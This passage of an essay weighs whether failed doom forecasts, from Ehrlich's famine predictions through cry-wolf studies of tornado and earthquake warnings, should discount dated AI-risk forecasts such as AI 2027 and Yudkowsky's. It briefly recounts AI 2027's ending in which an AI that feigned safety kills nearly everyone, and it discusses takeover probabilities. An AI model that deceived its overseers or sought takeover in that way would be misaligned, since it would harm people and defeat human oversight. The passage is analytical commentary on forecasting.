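Another reader defended people who can't follow the technical arguments. They find both the case for disaster and the rebuttal persuasive, and they know that experts on either side could out-argue them. So they fall back on the fact that many people have predicted the end of the world and it hasn't ended. That seems reasonable for someone with no decision to make, although it brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. A third reader argued more modestly that almost every new technology has attracted dire warnings and nearly all of them were mostly wrong, so people should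 start from a low probability of disaster and then look at the evidence about AI.

The best reply came out of a digression about teenagers. A teacher complained that whenever he says young people are in trouble, someone quotes Plato saying the same. Others noted that the quotation is probably fake, but one reader answered that it can be a good argument. If older people complain about the young in every century, whatever the young are like, their complaints are not evidence that anything is wrong. In the same way, if people sound the alarm about every new technology, dangerous or not, then an alarm about AI is not evidence of danger. This explains why a long list of false alarms can be relevant when a single one is not. However, the argument applies only to the alarm itself and does not weaken the evidence from experiments on AI systems. One commenter observed that it also works less well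 for explaining why leading researchers in the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are worried.

One critic thought Alexander had overreacted to Covid and was therefore probably overreacting to AI. Other readers disputed the claim about Covid, recalling people who had expected fewer than 10,000 American deaths, when it went on to kill more than a million Americans. One admitted that he had expected about 280 million deaths worldwide, 40 times the official toll. The critic may have been wrong about Covid, but his argument had a better form than the coffee thread's, because it was about the judgement of the person giving the new warning.

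### Same person, same method, same omission

A failed prediction is evidence against a new warning to the extent that the two share a forecaster, a method or an omission. The warnings that people dismiss by citing the failed predictions of the 1970s vary widely in how much they share with those predictions.

| Later warning | Same person? | Same method? | Same omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich's 2011 statement that society will collapse | Yes | Mostly | Yes, how people respond to shortages |
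| The 2023 version of World3, with a decline starting between 2024 and 2030 | No | Yes | Yes, prices |
| RCP8.5, when people treat it as a forecast | No | Partly, since it extends the growth of coal | Yes, cheap substitutes |
| Holdren's warnings about climate change | Yes | No, he relied on other scientists' research | Only in estimates of deaths |
| The warming that follows from a given amount of carbon dioxide | Almost never | No | No |

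The forecaster's identity matters most when people have to take his word. When Holdren told senators to follow the view of most researchers, his own record mattered less because they could ask those researchers. A shared method matters more than the forecaster's identity, since people who have never met can make the same error by using it. But a method can work for one forecast and fail for another, as extending a trend worked well for India's population in 1980 and badly for its food supply.

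The omission is usually the most important of the three and the hardest to check, because seeing what a forecast has left out takes some knowledge of the subject. The famine forecasts failed largely because plant breeders, farmers and parents changed what they were doing in time. To use that failure against a warning about AI, a critic needs to argue that people would again see the trouble coming and have time to respond, while whoever gives the warning needs to explain why they would not.

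## What missed predictions do to public trust

A failed prediction may stop people from listening to the next warning, even when it is poor evidence about that warning. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. Ehrlich's famine forecast had plainly failed by 1980, yet he won two major prizes ten years later. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the dam-failure siren has gone off by mistake several times. Nautilus reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and waits for residents who no longer come. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision.

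Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. They have studied it mostly with warnings of storms and electric shocks, and hardly at all with forecasts like Ehrlich's.

### 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collects 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates for 48 of them had passed, and none of those 48 had come true.

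The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 20 years away. If they had all concerned the same approaching disaster, the later forecasts should have left much less time. The steady gap of about 20 years suggests that people choose a date close enough to worry an audience but too far off for anyone to check soon. But 11 forecasts are very few, and the 79 did not all concern the same disaster. The count also depends on how researchers treat warnings such as Noel Brown's in 1989, which gave a deadline for acting but no date for the catastrophe.

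About 43% of the forecasts made no mention of uncertainty, and these had a larger presence on the web than the others. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists, so Rode and Fischbeck suggest that when the media favour non-scientists, they may be biased against uncertainty rather than science. That is plausible, but a politician or a prince would attract more attention than a climate modeller even if both were equally certain, and 79 forecasts is a small sample for separating the two explanations. Under either explanation, people are most likely to come across forecasts that don't mention uncertainty, and those will look worst if they fail.

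Rode and Fischbeck also argue that scientists who try to present a united front may make the danger seem more serious and themselves less credible. They counted forecasts and measured their visibility but did not measure trust, so their study could not test this or show whether the 48 failed forecasts changed anyone's mind.

### Electric shocks and icy roads

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, ran many of the early experiments on false alarms and collected them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers of an imminent electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They reacted less to the next threat, and the effect was fairly strong across the series. In one version, three successive warnings filled the three minutes before the shock, and volunteers could protect themselves at any point. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz thought the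 timing of this decision might explain how fear and self-protection were related, so he limited the time to decide in the next experiment.

Breznitz needed a measure of fear that did not rely on what people said. He and Hess had already used heart rate in an earlier experiment, *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*. They made 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock and gave half of them a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Heart rates in that half showed less fear, apparently because people had begun to relax when the task ended. So a lower heart rate does not always mean that someone has stopped believing a warning, and a fall in fear is weaker evidence of lost trust than a failure to take precautions.

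A later experiment measured precautions directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. According to *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015), each of the 354 students had a monthly budget of $35,000. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and not salting them on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students also got advice on whether to salt.

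With those costs, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%, because one $5,000 penalty costs as much as five nights of salt. Good advice therefore produces many false alarms. The standard adviser recommended salting on 45 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 29 of them (64%). A more cautious adviser recommended it on 56 nights, and 38 of those (68%) were false alarms. Students with the more cautious adviser followed its recommendations less often, trusted them less and earned less money.

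LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate, and it was not symmetrical. Reducing false alarms slightly below the standard rate did not significantly change how often students followed the advice, and reducing them to a very low rate made students' decisions worse. Telling students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms did. A student who knows that the chance of freezing is 30% has no reason to feel misled when the temperature stays above freezing.

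### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Because the share varies from place to place, researchers can check whether people take warnings less seriously where false alarms are more common.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries, after accounting for other differences such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. The study also found that false alarms led to about as many deaths as earlier warnings prevented, so the Weather Service could not expect to reduce casualties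 by issuing warnings more freely or by waiting until forecasters were surer.

The link between false alarms and tornado deaths is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory, because deaths do not depend on what people remember or say they would do. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms might have more tornado deaths for another reason that the analysis missed.

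For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings what they had done, within a month of each event. Each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds that residents had protected themselves by about 2%, and the drop was steeper for sheltering. If half the residents protected themselves in a county where 60% of warnings were false, for example, about 40% would do so where 80% were false.

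Yet most of these people did not think they had many false alarms. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of the warnings had been false. People's impressions of how common false alarms were also did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how people could lose faith because of false alarms they don't remember, unless they learn from experience without keeping count. Trainor and colleagues advise significant caution about their result.

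*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found nearly the opposite in four online surveys of 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states, conducted in 2016. Nearly 90% of the tornado warnings in an average respondent's county had been false over the previous five years, but people estimated 39%, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual local rate. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken action. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

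Lim and colleagues also found that people mostly reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not arrive, and no more anger than during the warning. Some 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 44% said they would be more critical of it. These surveys may have missed a real effect, because false alarms were so common that few counties had reliable warnings to compare against. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

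*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), another large regional survey, found that people who thought the warning system inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. Unlike in the other two surveys, people's impressions of accuracy depended partly on the local record. But respondents answered the questions about accuracy, trust and behaviour at the same time, and someone who distrusts the government for other reasons may simply assume that its tornado warnings are poor.

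In one study, false alarms seemed to deter few people from evacuating for later hurricanes, even though evacuating is far more disruptive than spending ten minutes in a basement. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina. Dow (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, describes interviews that she and Susan Cutter organised within two weeks of the second storm, including 271 with residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and about three quarters made the same choice both times. Asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would not leave, but only a few of those blamed earlier false alarms, and most thought their homes were safe.

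Fran was the stronger storm, which may have hidden some loss of trust in the order to leave. One sign of such a loss was that 15 to 18% of people named the Weather Channel, a cable station, as their most reliable source of information, while only 6 to 8% named the governor's office. Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor part in people's decisions, but that official advice had lost credibility. Residents were still willing to leave, but they wanted to look at the storm's track and decide for themselves.

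Her result agrees with older research. *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006) summarises a 1991 review of surveys taken after at least twelve hurricanes, which found that the great majority of people who evacuate unnecessarily once will leave again. People may also forgive a false alarm more readily than a failure to warn. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* compares two volcanoes on this point. People later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the expected eruption did not follow, while officials who failed to warn people about Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia faced lasting criticism.

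In places where nearly nine in ten tornado warnings are false, studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is modest, and some surveys do not find it at all. If the effect were as strong as critics of environmental warnings assume, it should be clear in such places. But tornado warnings are easier to believe and follow than famine forecasts, because everyone knows that tornadoes happen, the warning lasts less than an hour, and people can protect themselves with little effort or expense. People would have to give up much more to heed a warning that calls for decades of higher taxes or fewer children, so they may need less of an excuse to ignore it.

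### The earthquake that was due in December 1990

The closest parallel to Ehrlich's forecast is an earthquake prediction by Iben Browning, a business consultant. He gave even odds of a large earthquake in the central United States within a day or two of 3 December 1990. Seismologists rejected his reasoning, but newspapers and television covered the prediction heavily. Many schools closed, and the earthquake did not happen.

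Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major questioned the same panel of people before and after the predicted date. According to the abstract that Mileti and colleagues reprint, 46.7% said afterwards that they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction, and 16.7% said they would pay more. Atwood and Major thought the news media had contributed substantially to this effect, although people did not blame the media for it.

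The loss of attention is much clearer here than in the surveys of tornadoes and hurricanes. One man had predicted a specific day, and everyone could see that he was wrong. That fits the view in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* that people stop complying fastest when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. Browning had allowed an even chance that he was wrong, but few people remember the odds given with a failed forecast.

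Even so, the panel members were only saying what they expected to do. They might have acted differently if the government's own seismologists had warned them a year later. They were also answering a question about earthquake predictions, and nobody asked whether Browning's failure had made them doubt flood warnings or doctors.

Critics who cite Ehrlich against climate science rely on distrust spreading from one subject and group of experts to another. Each field study of false alarms covers repeated warnings about a single danger, usually from a single agency, so these studies cannot show whether a biologist's mistake about famine in 1968 makes anyone doubt a physicist's estimate of warming in 2026.

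### When scientists revise a projection

Experiments on the COVID-19 models of 2020 come closer to testing this, because they measured trust in science as well as trust in a particular forecast. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They varied who criticised the models and how much uncertainty people heard about, and also measured support for policies based on science.

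Playing down the uncertainty could raise support in the short term. But when people learned that projections had been reversed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell. Stressing the uncertainty from the start could also reduce trust in some contexts. A forecaster who wants action now therefore has a reason to sound certain, as Ehrlich admitted doing, even though this may later reduce trust in other scientists.

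Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism of the models damaged trust more when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans. One explanation is that people expected Republicans to criticise the models and so learned little when they did. If the same is true of climate, Trump's lists of failed predictions may have persuaded few people who did not already agree with him, while an environmentalist who admitted the failures could persuade many more. Kreps and Kriner did not test this, and a pandemic model that changes within weeks differs from a forecast that fails after ten years.

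Lower trust might also matter less than people assume. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* (2025) reports experiments that tried to change people's trust in science and measured the effects. The third experiment put about 1,440 people into either a high-trust or a low-trust group. The groups then differed in trust by nearly half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a survey experiment, but they did not differ detectably in their intentions to protect their health, their fear, or their weariness with the pandemic. People who trust science tend to follow health advice more, but their trust and their behavior may both result from something else, such as their politics or upbringing.

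One brief experiment cannot reproduce the effect of hearing for thirty years that scientists always exaggerate. But it does mean that researchers who find that trust fell after a failed prediction still have to show that the drop changed how people act.

### Gallup's question about exaggeration

Since 1997 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, gets it about right or underestimates it. In the first survey, 31% said the news exaggerated it. That share was 30% in 2001, 35% in 2008 and 41% in 2009. It reached 48% in 2010, the highest up to then, and fell over the following years.

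The timing of the rise does not fit well with the idea that too many failed predictions caused it. Many of the best-known deadlines fell at the end of the century, including those set by Ehrlich and Holdren in 1971 and by Mostafa Tolba in 1982. They all passed between the surveys of 1998 and 2001, and the figure hardly moved. The big increase came between 2008 and 2010, when the United States went through a deep recession, Congress debated a bill to limit carbon emissions, and somebody published emails stolen from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Failures may matter only once someone publicises them, in which case we could learn little from the date of the deadline.

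The split between the parties is harder to explain by failed predictions alone.

| Share saying the news exaggerates global warming | 2008 | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59% | 66% | 69% |
| Independents | 33% | 44% | 34% |
| Democrats | About 20% | About 20% | 4% |

Republicans and Democrats lived through the same failed predictions. If those failures had shaped opinion directly, both groups should have moved in the same direction, though perhaps not equally far. Instead, Democrats almost stopped saying that the news exaggerated, while Republicans said it slightly more often. The failures may still have mattered to Republicans, because their politicians and favourite commentators kept reminding them. But in that case the effect depended on the reminders, and the same commentators also said that climate policy would destroy jobs and that climate scientists were dishonest.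 Fossil fuel companies paid for some of this. Anyone who heard a lot about Ehrlich probably heard the rest, so we cannot tell from a poll which part persuaded them.

Robert Brulle and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes. They combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of how worried Americans were about climate change, and compared it with the weather, the economy, news coverage and politicians' actions. Politicians' statements and votes had the largest effect, and the economy also had a strong effect. Extreme weather made no noticeable difference. The study did not include failed predictions as a possible cause, and doing so would have been difficult because there is no quarterly data on how many people have heard about them.

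Gallup's question is about the news, so a person who trusts climate scientists but dislikes television reporters could reasonably answer "exaggerated". Gallup also does not ask people for their reasons. Even if it did, people who mentioned Ehrlich might have doubted global warming before they heard of him, and found his failed predictions a convenient argument afterwards.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

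A decisive study would choose at random who learns about a failed prediction. One group would read Ehrlich's actual famine forecast and what happened afterward. A second would read the same text plus a sentence calling today's climate scientists his heirs, as Trump did at Davos. A third would read about Ehrlich's butterfly research, so that they had also just heard of him but not of his failed forecast. Everyone would then judge several new warnings, including one from Ehrlich, a famine forecast from someone else, a projection of warming and a warning about AI.

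Comparing the answers would show how far distrust spreads. Reasonable readers of the forecast would lose a lot of confidence in Ehrlich, some in the other famine forecast and very little in the projection of warming. If readers lost equal confidence in all the warnings, critics would be right that failed predictions damage trust in general, even though that reaction would be unreasonable. The researchers should also pay participants for accurate bets and question them again a month later, because many effects of reading a short text soon fade.

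The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people. For a small effect of 0.1, that is 1,600 people per group, or 4,800 for all three. Testing whether the effect differs between Republicans and Democrats takes about four times as many people, if the difference between the parties is as large as the effect itself. The experiments on COVID-19 models had more than 6,000 participants in total, which would still be too few to reliably detect a party difference of that size.

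Nobody seems to have run an experiment of this kind on Ehrlich's predictions, or on predictions about climate or AI, so Sabin's view that Ehrlich's bet with Simon helped to polarise the climate debate also remains untested.

Researchers can no longer find out what people thought of famine forecasts before and after Ehrlich's failed, unless an old survey included the question. For later warnings, they could follow Atwood and Major and interview the same people before and after a predicted date. Greta Thunberg's eight-year deadline for limiting warming to 1.5°C, for example, falls in about 2028, and some AI forecasts have earlier deadlines. The first interviews must take place before the date passes, because people who already know how a prediction turned out don't reliably remember how much they once believed it.

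## AI predictions with dates, and how opponents compare them with Ehrlich's

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher who takes the dangers of AI seriously put the chance of this at about 6%, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

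Anthropic's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and it could come true without anyone dying. Other claims are about when AI might kill people, or what would happen if somebody built a superhuman system. Opponents often quote all of these as if they were predictions of doom by a certain year.

### The warnings in their own words

Most of the warnings concern misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. People may be unable to stop such a system if it is much more capable than they are.

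On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he had left the company. In *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Welch (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that he and others did believe this, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. In November Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or damage such as a major war. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Hubinger and Shlegeris. He complains that Hubinger mentioned extinction as if it were a fun fact, and that Shlegeris buried it in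 dry qualifications.

| Kind of claim | Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | None |
| Capability | Authors of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2027 is the "modal (most likely) year" for human-level AI | 2027 | Under 50%, since their median dates were later |
| Catastrophe by a date | Coxon, September 2026 | "could kill us all" | End of the decade | None |
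| Catastrophe by a date | Hubinger, September 2026 | "could kill all humans" | 2036 | More than 10% |
| Catastrophe by a date | Shlegeris, November 2026 | "dead or enslaved", or caught in the damage | November 2027 | "maybe 20%" |
| Conditional warning | Eliezer Yudkowsky, March 2023 | If someone builds superhuman AI, "literally everyone on Earth will die" | None | "most likely result" |

Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. This estimate does not fit the table because, as the psychologist Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, it has no date. Without one, survivors can never show that the estimate was wrong.

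Hubinger's estimate has a date, but a miss would be only weak evidence against it. If people are still here in 2036, a reader who began undecided between his 10% and a sceptic's 1% should lower their confidence in Hubinger's figure only from 50% to 48%, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48. For Shlegeris's 20%, the same reader's confidence would fall to 45% after a year, and to about 26% if he repeated the estimate every year for five years and nothing happened. Ehrlich predicted famine outright, so a single missed deadline would count much more heavily against his prediction.

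Coxon's "could" has the same weakness as the "could" in the forecast of a billion deaths that Senator Vitter asked Holdren about. But Coxon also made a factual claim about what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger confirmed that it was true of him.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known AI forecast with dates is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. It is a story about the next few years of AI development, told month by month from 2027, in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable.

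"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, appear in mid-2025. They are impressive but unreliable, and most useful to programmers. OpenBrain, a fictional company, then builds the largest data centres in history, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China starts to nationalise its AI research and sends over 80% of its new chips to one site. By late 2026 the stock market is up 30% for the year, junior programmers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

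During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down and keeps control. In the other, an AI that has only pretended to be safe kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

Even in the worse ending, humanity does not die out in 2027, but the year in the title made the scenario easy to misread. The business magazine Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The blogger daveshap (2025) came closer in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, writing that the authors expected AI to take over by 2027 unless developers paused for four months.

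*AI 2027* calls itself a scenario and "one of many possible futures", but it also says "Our goal is predictive accuracy". Its authors therefore cannot say they were not predicting anything, as the MIT team did about *The Limits to Growth*. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wrote down what they thought most likely on the main points, then had to fill in details, such as the AI's exact goals, that they knew were individually unlikely.

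### How the authors' own dates moved

The authors' most likely year was 2027, but their medians were later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is an even chance that the event will have happened. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still have a median of 2031 because the rest of the probability is spread over several decades.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two men's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The last row below applies a shift of about a year and a half, which AI Futures Project later reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

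| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January figures as a retreat from 2027, but they made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with new medians or with the output of a computer model. Kokotajlo's median did move more than three years later between January 2025 and January 2026. It then moved earlier again, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than he expected. He and Lifland follow a measure of the longest programming tasks an AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need.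 The measure comes from METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, and now think it doubles every four or four and a half.

For decades, the climate forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected put catastrophe about 20 years away. In 2018, Kokotajlo expected AGI in about 50 years, and in April 2026 he expected it in about three. Someone who wanted to keep the date too distant to test would not have moved it so close, though this doesn't show that he is right.

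Wennerberg reports that by November 2026 the group expected an AI able to match the research staff of an AI company sometime in 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI. From then on, the dates would assume that companies went as fast as the technology permitted. That is a sensible thing to estimate, but if a government does intervene, a missed date would no longer prove the forecast wrong.

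### How its checkable claims stand

The AI Futures Project has graded its own AI 2027 predictions twice. In February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, it estimated that progress on the measurable claims was at about 65% of the forecast pace and found most of the descriptive claims on schedule. By mid-2026, its estimate of the pace had risen to between 70 and 90%.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | What happened |
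|---|---|
| Best score on a standard test of fixing software faults reaches 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October 2025 |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months |
| Coding is the first big use, in early 2026 | Correct |
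| China merges its AI research efforts in mid-2026 | No sign of it by then |
| China's best models are about six months behind | Roughly right |

The two grades are not quite comparable because, for the second, the forecasters dropped old predictions from the average. These included the software-test scores for mid-2025, one of their clearer misses, so part of the improvement may come from what they chose to count. Readers have also complained that some claims are too vague to grade. One asked how often a company would have to update its models to meet a prediction that it would do so "frequently".

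The claim that AI would speed up AI research is the most important and the hardest to check. The mid-2026 update quotes estimates that AI makes programmers between 1.04 and 4 times as fast. The low estimate comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and the high one from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo settled on 2. Programming is only part of AI research, so research as a whole speeds up by less. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code.

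Kokotajlo also uses the grades to forecast. In the scenario, an AI that can replace a company's programmers arrives about 20 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27 months, and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 33 months and arrive in early 2028. This assumes that the pace stays constant, and von Foerster's population curve shows how such assumptions can fail. AI 2027 itself says that its account is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the advance it describes for 2027 might go five times faster or slower.

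The AI forecasts were most accurate where they extended trends in computing, spending and technical ability, and less accurate where they depended on what a government would do. Climate modellers had a similar record, doing better on physics than on emissions. All the AI claims graded so far come from the least alarming part of the story, and a correct revenue forecast is little evidence about whether an AI would want to kill anyone.

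Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", got several things right. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and predicted AI systems that reason step by step in words, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander is a friendly judge, since he co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, but those three predictions are easy to check.

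The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. The respondents' errors went in both directions, whereas nearly all the famine forecasters erred in the same direction.

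### Yudkowsky gives dates, then stops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for longer than almost anyone, used to put dates on his predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010. He thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superhuman AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small institute's AI to surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel, an AI policy researcher, collected these statements in a 2022 essay urging people to defer less to Yudkowsky. By then Yudkowsky had long been telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

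The same man made both forecasts and both failed, which is a reason to discount any date he might offer now. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Kokotajlo's forecasts, which rely on measurements of systems that did not exist in 2001.

In December 2021 Yudkowsky explained that he no longer named years because he considered it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that any probability he put into words would be worse than his intuition. He conceded that he behaved like someone whose median estimate fell well before 2050. A few weeks later he made an exception, giving at least a 16% chance that by 2025 an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected slower progress, gave 8%. Systems built by OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, so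 Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, though both men had thought the result unlikely.

Since then Yudkowsky's main warning has been conditional and undated, as in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing, as with an ice cube melting in hot water. The MIT team defended World3 in the same way, comparing it to describing the path of a ball thrown upwards. This defence works if the listener already accepts the mechanism, as people do with ice and gravity, but Yudkowsky's critics dispute that a superhuman AI would kill people at all.

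### The bet on 2030

Yudkowsky did bet on one date. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

Simon and Ehrlich could settle their bet after ten years because both expected to be alive. A pessimist who wins a bet on human extinction can't collect afterward, so the optimist has to pay first, while the pessimist can still use the money. The bet is effectively a loan that the pessimist repays only if humanity survives.

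This makes it hard to work out what Yudkowsky believed. Let p be the chance that AI ends the world by 2030, and r the yearly interest rate above inflation. He gains on average if the repayment, allowing for the 13 years' delay and the chance that he never has to make it, is worth less than the $100 he received:

(1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)¹³ < 100

With no interest, the terms suit him only if p is above 50%. At 3% interest, a debt grows to about 1.47 times its original size in 13 years, so p needs to be only 27%. At 5.5%, a debt doubles in that time anyway, so the terms suit him even if p is zero. Anyone who would otherwise have borrowed on a credit card should have accepted, whatever he thought about AI.

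Yudkowsky also said, not entirely seriously, that he wanted to use Caplan's perfect record of winning bets to benefit humanity.

The bet covers only the end of the world, so Yudkowsky would still have to pay if AI killed a billion people in 2029. In autumn 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

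### "False prophets" from 2023 to 2026

The fullest comparison with Ehrlich is Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), which Human Progress (2023) republished. It opens with Ehrlich's line that the end would come within 15 years and says a reader might take it for Yudkowsky's. It then repeats Stewart Brand's question about how many years must pass without the world ending, asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and answers that he never will.

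The question is fair, and the Caplan bet answers only part of it, since Yudkowsky agreed to pay if he loses in 2030 but not to change his mind. His warning has no deadline because it depends on an event. It would fail if somebody built a superhuman AI in roughly today's conditions and people survived alongside it for years. That is a real test, but nobody has defined "superhuman" precisely enough to stop him from saying that AI doesn't qualify.

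The essay is less careful about what Yudkowsky said. It quotes him as saying that the most likely result of building such an AI is that everyone dies, but replaces the words "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" with an ellipsis. It also adds the word "only" when it reports that he gave children conceived in 2022 a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Those children reach kindergarten in about 2027 or 2028, but a "fair chance" is too vague to be proved wrong whether or not they survive.

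The essay's strongest parallel compares forced sterilisation in India with Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to destroy unauthorised data centres by airstrike. It argues that stopping AI would also cause deaths by delaying new drugs. Ehrlich failed to consider the harm his remedies could do, and anyone who proposes bombing data centres has to consider the harm that could follow.

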